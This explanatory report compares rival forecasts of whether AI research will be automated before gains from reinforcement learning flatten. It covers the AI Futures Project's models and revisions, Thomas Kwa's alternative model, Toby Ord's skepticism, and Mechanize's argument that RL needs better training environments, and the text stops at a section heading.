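# Will AI research be automated before the gains from reinforcement learning flatten? How rival forecasts answer

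## The two events and what each forecaster expects

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that later attempts score higher. Much of language models' progress in mathematics, coding and long computer tasks since late 2024 has come from RL. Forecasters disagree about how long those gains will continue, and in particular about whether they will flatten before AI systems can take over the research that improves AI. Forecasters also define both events, the flattening of gains from RL and the automation of AI research, in more than one way.

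### From text to graded tasks

Developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model produces fluent text and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it performs poorly at work. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that internet text was enough to solve language processing but not to produce reliable agents. The three founded Mechanize, which builds training tasks for RL.

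Developers then train the model with RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. Suppose a lending library's software charges the wrong fine whenever a loan runs across 29 February. The developer gives the model the code, a complaint about the fault, and tools to edit and run files. When the model stops, a grader runs thirty tests that the model has not seen and awards 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. If three of eight attempts pass, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in those three more likely and the steps in the other five less likely. Real runs repeat this many times. Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning model went through 90 rounds of 64 problems, with eight attempts at each problem, or about 46,000 attempts in total, according to Josh You at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The code, tools and grader make up an RL environment,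 and RL on many-step tasks with tools, like the library repair, is called agentic RL.

A test suite makes grading easy, but it covers only part of an engineer's job. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is much harder to automatically grade whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent understood a customer who had no full specification in mind.

Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and RL, in which the model studies large amounts of synthetic reasoning. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?") reports a podcast conversation in which Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that this mid-training already brings a model 80% of the way to its final state after RL. If he is right, some of the progress credited to RL comes from the earlier data. Millidge also said that a pass or fail can teach a model so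 much because it carries only the information that matters, whereas imitation forces the model to match every word of an example, including the irrelevant ones. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic about how little information a pass or fail carries, arguing that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as predicting text does.

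A finished model also uses computation whenever it answers, and this inference compute grows with the length of the reasoning that the model writes out first. RL made long reasoning useful. In one comparison that Ord examined, RL improved a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but most of the gain came from letting the model make good use of reasoning about thirty times as long. Developers pay for training once but for inference at every use, so gains that depend on longer reasoning cost them more each time the model answers.

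### Three ways for the gains to flatten

Flattening means a lasting fall in how much capability developers gain from RL. It can happen because compute growth slows, each tenfold increase in compute adds less capability than the last, or performance nears a ceiling.

Slower compute growth is the easiest to foresee. OpenAI's o3 model used ten times as much RL compute as its predecessor o1 and came out four months later. You argued in 2025 that a developer can keep up that pace only while RL is a small part of its training compute. Once RL takes as much compute as the largest training runs, its growth has to fall to that of training compute as a whole, which Epoch AI put at about fourfold a year. You thought this might happen within a year. Even if every tenfold increase keeps bringing the same improvement, the yearly gain from added compute would then drop by four-fifths, from three such improvements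 at tenfold every four months to about 0.6 (log₁₀ 4) at fourfold a year. You allowed that progress might stay fast anyway, since better data or algorithms may have contributed more than compute.

OpenAI plotted the scores of o1 and o3 on a mathematics competition against RL compute on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute brought roughly equal gains. If the returns to each tenfold increase were falling, the line would bend. Ord's pessimism does not depend on such a bend. He claims that the line was shallow all along, with a tenfold increase in RL compute worth about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute, and that developers could overlook this while RL cost them almost nothing. He therefore predicts something closer to a halt in compute growth, because of cost, than to a collapse in what RL can teach.

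A curve can also level off because it reaches a ceiling. No model can score above 100% on a test, even if it could still learn more. The base model can impose a ceiling too. Millidge said, in the conversation that 张 reported, that a developer who keeps training the same base model will see it saturate at some point, which is why developers eventually start again from a new one. Saturation counts as flattening only if the next base model fails to raise the ceiling.

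### From automated coding to automated research

The automation of AI research also happens in stages. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes how AI might take over the work of improving AI. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since defined a series of milestones, the lowest of which is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AC as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project describes the Superhuman Coder of *AI 2027*, which does all the coding work of a company's best engineers faster and more cheaply, as "somewhat stronger" than AC.

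A company with an AC may still need people to run its research, because someone has to choose which experiments to code and work out what the results mean. The group calls this skill research taste. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as an AI whose research taste matches that of the top human researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also define this milestone by a choice, in which the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a higher milestone, at which an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence is above that.

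Other forecasters use different endpoints. Erdil and colleagues consider software engineering fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with that expertise, whether for coding, planning, testing or coordinating between teams. Ord's endpoint is transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress.

Which event comes first can depend on how each is defined. If flattening means slower compute growth, it would come before SAR even on one of the most aggressive forecasts of automation, since You's projection put the slowdown at around 2026 and the AI Futures Project now expects SAR in 2027. If flattening means a ceiling, SAR may well come first. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found in October that pretraining, RL, longer inference and agent scaffolding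 (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) had all kept working, so a ceiling would have to appear soon to come before SAR in 2027. And if automation means the full automation of software engineering in Mechanize's sense, every kind of flattening has more time to happen first.

The gains from RL could also flatten between two capability milestones. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI because they think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research. On that view, RL might keep producing gains long enough to automate AI research, then weaken before AI masters the rest of office work. Automation would then come before flattening if the milestone is SAR, but after it if the milestone is TED-AI.

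### Why the order matters

Automating AI research could create a feedback loop. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. If SAR arrives while RL is still producing gains, a company can assign a very large workforce to finding the next source of progress before those gains flatten. If the gains flatten early, human researchers have to find that source themselves, with whatever help existing models can give. In the conversation that 张 reported, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, described the bad case. He said further progress may need fundamentally new techniques that current AI cannot help to invent, and would then stall.

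Early automation would not guarantee runaway progress. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that test their ideas. Davidson thinks the roughly twofold speed-up so far rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back, but that a shortage could still slow research later. In some simulations by the AI Futures Project, the feedback loop dies out because research taste improves too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

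The two events are not independent either. Davidson attributes part of the recent acceleration to progress having become easier, and gives RL as his example. If gains from RL flattened, the last link of the loop would therefore weaken just when automated researchers were meant to be strengthening the first. The loop also starts before SAR. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI already makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

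### Where the forecasters stand

The AI Futures Project has the earliest dates and revises them often. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their medians were somewhat later. The December 2025 model put the Superhuman Coder at 2032. The forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Brendan Halstead still gave AC only a 60% chance by January 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. By November, the new update's authors all thought SAR likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put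 the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Writers for Epoch AI hold different positions. One of them, You, gave no date for automation. According to the AI Futures Project, Epoch's GATE model, which estimates the training compute needed for artificial general intelligence, gives 2034 with its median settings. Erdil and Barnett of Mechanize, who wrote for the same Epoch newsletter as You, expect the full automation of software engineering to come "surprisingly late", probably after AI has taken over a large share of other white-collar jobs. The AI Futures Project expects the opposite order, with AI mastering AI research before most other office work.

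In October 2025, Ord expected a further tenfold increase in RL compute to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2026, gives Ord's median for transformative AI as 2038, though Ord would not rule it out within nine months. In the same interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that AI self-improvement might not work. The median is a weak summary of his view because he argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a wide spread of dates. He gives no date for AC or SAR.

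| Forecaster | Latest date or claim | Made | Milestone meant | Order implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Lifland and colleagues | SAR likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | SAR | Automation before returns fall or a ceiling arrives (inferred) |
| Epoch AI authors: You, at Epoch AI | RL compute growth falls to about fourfold a year, perhaps within a year; progress may slow | 2025 | None for automation | Slower compute growth first (inferred) |
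| Mechanize founders: Erdil and colleagues | RL soon short of realistic environments; full automation late, with no date | May 2025 | No need for software engineering expertise | Shortage first, automation later (stated); RL recovers as environments improve (inferred) |
| Toby Ord: Ord and Wiblin | Cheap growth in RL compute nearly over; median of 2038 | October 2025; August 2026 | Transformative AI; no date for AC or SAR | Slower compute growth first (inferred) |

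The inference for the AI Futures Project is the least certain of the four. Its model has no separate term for a shortage of RL environments and assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, cites data bottlenecks as a reason his own AC date is later than the model's. Mechanize sees the shortage as a problem that more and better environments would solve, and its founders expect RL to carry models the rest of the way.

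## Simulation models: the AI Futures Project's path through automated coding

In *AI 2027*, RL keeps producing gains until AI has taken over coding, and the automated coders then sustain those gains. In January 2027 of the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain is training a model, Agent-2, almost continuously by RL on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, which Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate costs roughly $4 billion a year.

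Two breakthroughs in March produce Agent-3. One lets the model carry its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers, which hold far more information than written words. The other is a more efficient form of iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, a developer has a model use a lot of computation to improve its answer to a problem, then trains the model to reach equally good answers quickly. AlphaGo learned to play Go this way, with RL as the training step. Early versions for language models needed tasks with checkable answers, but in the scenario, models have become good enough at judging subjective work for OpenBrain to use the method much more widely.

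OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman coder. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. Even so, the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, and because about half of AI progress comes from added compute, overall progress is only twice as fast. Research taste is now the weak point, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it is hard to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce. OpenBrain therefore has its automated coders build RL environments for taste. A thousand copies of the model get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and they score higher for more impressive progress. By June the company prefers near-continuous RL to starting new giant training runs.

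In the scenario, automated coding comes first and ends the shortage of RL environments. This works only if graders can judge how impressive a piece of research is and skill learned in these environments carries over to real research.

### How the 2025 forecast reached 2027

The date came from a supplement to the scenario, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which defines the superhuman coder numerically. A company has one when it could use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

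Their simpler method extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task, measured in human time, a model can complete at a given success rate. That length is the model's time horizon, usually stated at 50% success, though the supplement used 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic took the horizon to be doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 working months. Lifland's median was ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

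Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take six years and end in 2031. Lifland gave steady growth a 45% chance. He gave the same chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The 16 doublings would then take about three years. The simulation also lets AI speed up research along the way, which makes the date earlier still. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027.

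The more detailed method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with automatic scores. A fitted curve suggested that AI would match the best humans on it in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed the gaps that would remain between such an AI and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each would take to close. Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months, including 18 for longer tasks and 6 for working from a vague description without ready-made tests.

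That 6-month gap is largely a guess about how well skills learned on easily graded tasks transfer to vaguer work. Jurkovic put it at 3 months, partly because he found it plausible that RL on easily graded tasks would generalise well. Forecasters from FutureSearch, whom Lifland and Jurkovic had asked for independent estimates, put it at 18 months. They pointed out that AI agents working on RE-Bench had consulted the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, against 3.4 times for human experts. Lifland partly shared this concern. His interval stretched to 45 months because models might keep improving at easily graded tasks by trying many things and seeing what scored well, without acquiring the general reasoning that vaguer work needs.

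After the forecasters allowed for factors outside both methods, their median dates for the superhuman coder were 2030 (Lifland), 2028 (Jurkovic) and 2033 (FutureSearch).

### What the critics and the authors corrected

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the supplement, and superexponential growth was one of the main points in dispute. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, or 45 months here. Any horizon, whether a month or a million years, would then arrive by the end of 2028. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and the evidence about which horizon a superhuman coder needs hardly matters.

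The AI Futures Project argues for superexponential growth because it expects AI systems to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, so the trend must have turned sharply upwards by that point. This is a reasonable argument that the turn will happen at some time, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland had already weakened the assumption in May 2025, replacing a fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that starts lower and rises as horizons lengthen.

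The group replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and used some of titotal's points in designing its next model. It agreed that a graph it had circulated did not represent a typical run of the simulation, and it dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth. It also liked titotal's analysis showing that the forecast for RE-Bench was inconsistent with the forecast for time horizons. It stood by its estimate of the highest possible RE-Bench score, which titotal had called a guess, because it thought fitting no curve would be worse.

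Other corrections moved the date more. The original simulation did not properly account for software progress getting harder as it goes on. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement, fixing this added 13 months to the time-horizon method. Together with smaller changes, this moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The authors later found a bug in how the code interpolated AI's effect on research between 2025 and the superhuman coder. In their example, AI should have been speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. Both mistakes had made the forecast too early, and the authors estimated the bug's effect at about nine months. Lifland had guarded against errors of this kind by setting his own median later than his model's, and he has kept doing so.

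### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The model that the group released in December 2025 measures AI capability by effective compute. This is the amount of training compute that a developer would need, using today's training methods, to match the best models of a given date. If C is the compute that goes into training and S is the efficiency of the software, effective compute is

E = C × S.

A tenfold rise in E can come from ten times as much computing or from methods that need a tenth as much.

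The model then calculates the share of coding tasks that AI can automate, which follows an S-shaped curve as E rises. The curve levels off slightly above 100%, so AI can do all of the coding at some finite E. Until then, the tasks AI can't yet automate slow coding as a whole, because more of one kind of code does little to replace another. The December version used the time-horizon trend to set the level of E at which AI becomes an AC.

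Coders implement experiments, which also need compute, so the model combines coding labour with experiment compute. Extra labour adds less and less once compute is the scarce input. The model multiplies the result by research taste, because a team that chooses better experiments learns more from the same number. In Lifland's December settings, a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AI's taste improves as E rises, at a rate the group estimated from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures.

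The product is research effort, R, which improves the software:

growth rate of S = R / S^β.

The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. When β is above zero, the same effort produces slower growth as the software gets better. Better software also raises E, which raises R by automating more coding and improving taste. In 38% of AI Futures Project simulations with Lifland's parameters, taste improved fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so better taste alone made each doubling of AI's speed-up of research come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

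When Lifland set every parameter to his median and kept superexponential growth, the new model forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031, about five years later than the old model's January 2027. About two of those years came from assuming that AI assistance has a smaller effect before coding is fully automated. Three other changes added about one year each: slower projected growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and revised parameters, mostly for time horizons. The group did not list a changed view of RL among the reasons.

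### Where reinforcement learning sits

The AI Futures Model has no separate term for RL. Extra compute for RL counts towards C, and better RL algorithms, graders and environments count towards S. The model can therefore represent flattening RL gains only as slower growth in effective compute.

The model handles slower compute growth best of the three kinds of flattening, because compute is an input and the group already projects its growth to slow. It has no direct way to represent a fall in the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Since August 2026 the group's website has shown capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. The model makes ECI a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. A user who believes that RL's returns are falling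 has to enter that belief indirectly, as slower software progress or, in the time-horizon version, as doublings that get harder. The model also has no ceiling for RL, only distant limits on intelligence as a whole.

The AI Futures Project itself has doubts about this scale, and wrote in the August update that training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". RL is a good reason for the doubt, because a unit of compute spent on it may improve checkable coding a great deal and research taste very little, while a unit spent on pretraining may do something closer to the reverse. In the model, both skills rise with the same E, so a gain in coding comes with a gain in taste.

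In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo leaned towards the view that time horizons had been growing faster since 2024 because companies had begun to scale up RL. Like Josh You of Epoch AI, he thought companies could not keep scaling RL that fast once it took most of the training compute. He expected growth in time horizons to fall back towards its long-run average. When he reran the model with plain exponential growth in time horizons and his other settings unchanged, AC arrived in 2034. When he also assumed that the RL era's apparent doubling time of about four months would continue, AC arrived in 2030, about four years earlier.

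In the same discussion, Kokotajlo thought that much larger versions of current systems, trained on orders of magnitude more varied RL environments, could automate all or nearly all AI research. This is in tension with his expectation of a slowdown, unless variety in the environments matters more than the compute used on them, or slower growth is still enough to reach AC. The model cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

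In December Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, to allow for unknown errors and for data bottlenecks, which the model leaves out. He guessed that including data bottlenecks in the model would lengthen timelines only "a bit", and mostly in cases where developers could not fully rely on synthetic data.

### The April revision and METR's objection

The slowdown that Kokotajlo expected had not appeared by April 2026. That month, he moved his median for AC to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements that showed a faster trend, and new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up the rapid growth seen since 2024. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5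 to 4.5.

Kokotajlo's central estimate had therefore become the pace that he had expected to fade. A few more months of fast growth are evidence against an early slowdown. They are weaker evidence about what will happen once RL takes up most of the training budget, which is when he had expected growth to slow back down.

Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for AC from three years to one. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings AC forward by about six months. It was a judgement about what coding automation requires, which no measurement of time horizons could have settled.

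Thomas Kwa of METR had objected in February to how heavily the forecast depended on such choices. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he pointed out that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, the same assumption that had dominated the 2025 model. Kwa suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to settle the parameter's value, and that more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work, would give a narrower range.

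His own model has eight parameters and does without time horizons:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β.

Here L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that remain, so when AI can do 90% of them, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. As in the larger model, f rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of effective compute, but it only approaches 100%. Kwa also left out superexponential growth and any separate effect of research taste. Most of these choices make the predicted date later.

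He assumed that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Across his range for the steepness of the curve, AI needs between about a thousand and 240 million times more effective compute to go from doing half of research tasks to doing 99%. At a constant 13-fold a year, that would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. In the full simulation, automation speeds up progress, slower compute growth after 2029 delays it, and the median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

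Kwa's forecast is useful support for the AI Futures Project because he reached the early 2030s without superexponential growth or superhuman taste, the project's two most contested assumptions that shorten its timeline. The support is only partly independent, since Kwa took his parameters from educated guesses, other timelines models and conversations. He also could not test the model on the past because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

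Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress hits a wall. By a wall he means that growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and laboratories find nothing new worth scaling. He lists four things that developers have already scaled (pretraining, RL from human feedback, inference and RL for agents) and suggests that even one or two more could keep progress going. On this view, RL can flatten without stopping automation, provided that something replaces it. But the fivefold yearly growth in software already includes whatever RL has contributed, so the forecast assumes that the replacement arrives on time.

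### Extrapolating uplift

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project accepted that time horizons were a weak foundation. It did not know which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. It added two other ways to forecast AC. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which it prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

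A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If it keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until AC is

doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Lifland and colleagues give the resulting date as May 2028.

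The authors think uplift minus 1 grows roughly exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. If slower progress halves the growth rate of that logarithm, uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months instead of every 5, and AC arrives in early 2030. The table shows this case and several others, all counted from mid-August 2026.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Months to AC | AC arrives |
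|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | About March 2030 |
| Doubling time of 5 months for a year, then 10 | 4.25 | 30 | About March 2029 |
| Uplift now of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift at AC of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Halving the pace of progress immediately delays AC by about 21 months, while halving it after a year delays AC by about nine, because by then AI has covered more than half of the distance to AC. In this calculation, RL would have to flatten soon or severely to delay AC by several years. The method does not determine RL's share of current progress, so it cannot be used to tell whether flattening RL would halve the pace or barely change it.

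Uncertainty about the endpoint matters much less than it did with time horizons. The full model's median for uplift at AC is 32, and using that figure instead of 20 delays the forecast by less than four months. Present uplift and its doubling time are the weaker inputs. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound on present uplift. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. At the high end, an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4.

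The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys are hard to compare because the earlier figure was the median among thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The authors reply that such a bias distorts the doubling time only if the bias has been growing. That is right if the bias multiplies uplift minus 1 by a constant, but a change in who answered the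 surveys could also look like growth.

The full model adds feedback from automated research and projected changes in compute and staff. It also lets uplift accelerate as AI approaches the ability to do all coding tasks.

### The August medians

Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for AC from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. He otherwise adopted the model's forecast but moved it one month earlier. Lifland again set his median later than the model's, though he allowed less for errors than he had with the 2025 model because the group had tested the new one more thoroughly. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the model gave too high a probability that AC would come soon.

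| Forecaster | Median for AC before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | None published | None published | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The last shift in the forecasts may be partly due to a change in the question. In August the authors agreed to forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of them had already assumed this, but their published notes had implied otherwise.

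The agreement between the three methods does little to settle whether RL will flatten first. Each method estimates how much effective compute AC requires, and the model then projects in the same way when developers will reach that level. The revenue method, for example, assumes that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, so it depends on ECI continuing to climb. If RL's gains flattened and effective compute grew more slowly, all three methods would give later dates. The same people also chose the parameters for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views.

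Halstead raised a different possible bottleneck, which is that AI's narrow technical ability might keep improving while its judgement and trustworthiness lag behind, so engineers would gain less from each further improvement. He thought the uplift trend already reflected some of this, but could slow further if the lagging qualities were harder to improve. RL on work that a program can grade would be an obvious cause of such a gap.

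### Checking the scenario against events

*AI 2027* also gave the group a forecasting method that does not use effective compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, they put it nearer 75%. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they chose and how they combined them. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo noted that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

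The individual measures varied widely around the average. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose much more slowly than the scenario had predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph that the group had circulated. AI's effect on research speed was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025.

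A single pace also assumes that the sources of progress stay as productive as they have been. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in training compute and human labour in February, their projected date for full coding automation at the 65% pace moved from late 2027 to mid-2028. They made no separate allowance for RL. Their best guess at the time, with very wide uncertainty, was that no training run had used more compute than GPT-4.5's, which was released a year earlier. If so, much of the progress they graded came from sources other than larger runs, and the shift of compute towards RL is a likely one. The 75% pace would then continue into 2027 only if RL, or something that replaces it, keeps producing gains at the same rate.

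## Arguments from economics and from building training tasks: Mechanize and the longer views at Epoch AI

The AI Futures Model assumes that training data will keep pace with algorithms. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett instead expected RL to run short of training tasks soon, so they launched Mechanize in April 2025 to build more. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded. Erdil and Besiroglu also thought that AI was decades away from doing everything that people do in remote jobs. They based that forecast mainly on economics, and it would stand even if Mechanize ended the shortage.

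### A company that sells RL environments

Mechanize sells RL environments to leading AI laboratories and doesn't train models itself. Its founders therefore had a financial interest in the claim that RL needs better environments. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu at length in 2025, had the same interest because he had invested in the company. Self-interest explains the founders' long timelines less well, because a company gains little by telling customers that its goal is twenty years away.

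On a page for job applicants, Mechanize describes how an engineer builds a task. The engineer finds something that the best current models cannot do, writes the instructions, and builds a grader from automatic tests and a rubric that another AI model applies. Tests are reliable but require very detailed instructions. A model with a rubric can judge work that is specified less exactly, though it may give the same solution different scores. The engineer then reads many failed attempts to check that the model lacked the skill and that the grader was fair. In one of the company's examples of an unfair grader, the instructions tell a model to push its work to the main branch. The model makes its own copy of the repository and pushes there, but the grader checks only the original and gives it a zero. A task takes about a week to build, and most of that time goes to checking and repairing the grader.

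In August 2026, Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Investors had valued the company at $500 million earlier in the year. Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) ("Google completes its talent acquisition of the start-up Mechanize"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, reportedly with more than ten engineers. Guive Assadi now runs what remains of Mechanize.

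The deal is good evidence that a leading laboratory found this skill scarce, but weaker evidence that richer environments will take RL all the way to general ability. Google had reason to pay for help with coding alone, because some of its recent models had done poorly at it. IT之家 also reports that the recruits work mainly on mid-training, so people who can build good tasks are useful outside RL too.

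### What narrow coding skill leaves out

In May 2025 Erdil and colleagues asked why models that already did better than most software engineers on narrow coding tasks still had to be watched closely by the engineers who used them. The models were unreliable, handled long contexts badly and had only a narrow range of skills as agents. RL had made them good at the tasks they practised and not much else. The founders called this "a data problem, not an algorithms problem", and compared it to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, where no amount of compute would have made up for the missing text.

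They asked readers to imagine learning software engineering inside one of the RL environments of the time. The learner would have no internet access or virtual machines, could not search old Slack messages, and could never work with more than two people at once. Someone who learned this way might become an excellent programmer but would have had no practice at much of the job.

Their remedy starts with recordings of professionals at work. RL can't teach a model anything from a task it always fails. If all eight attempts at the library's leap-year fault score zero, the algorithm has no successful steps to make more likely. Imitating professionals gets the model to succeed some of the time, and RL in realistic environments can then build on those successes. If the environments become varied enough, the founders expect models to learn on the job from their own successes and failures, without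 a purpose-built grader. They had the least evidence for this last step, which AI research would need most because a new research problem seldom comes with a grader.

The founders did not expect automated coding to quickly remove the need for engineers. Compilers already generate nearly all machine code, and libraries now let web developers do in a few lines what they wrote by hand in 2000, yet the number of software engineers grew. AI could write most code while people decide what to build. Such a company might well have reached the AI Futures Project's AC milestone while still employing many engineers, so part of the gap between the two groups' dates comes from their different definitions.

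### Ten thousand years of practice

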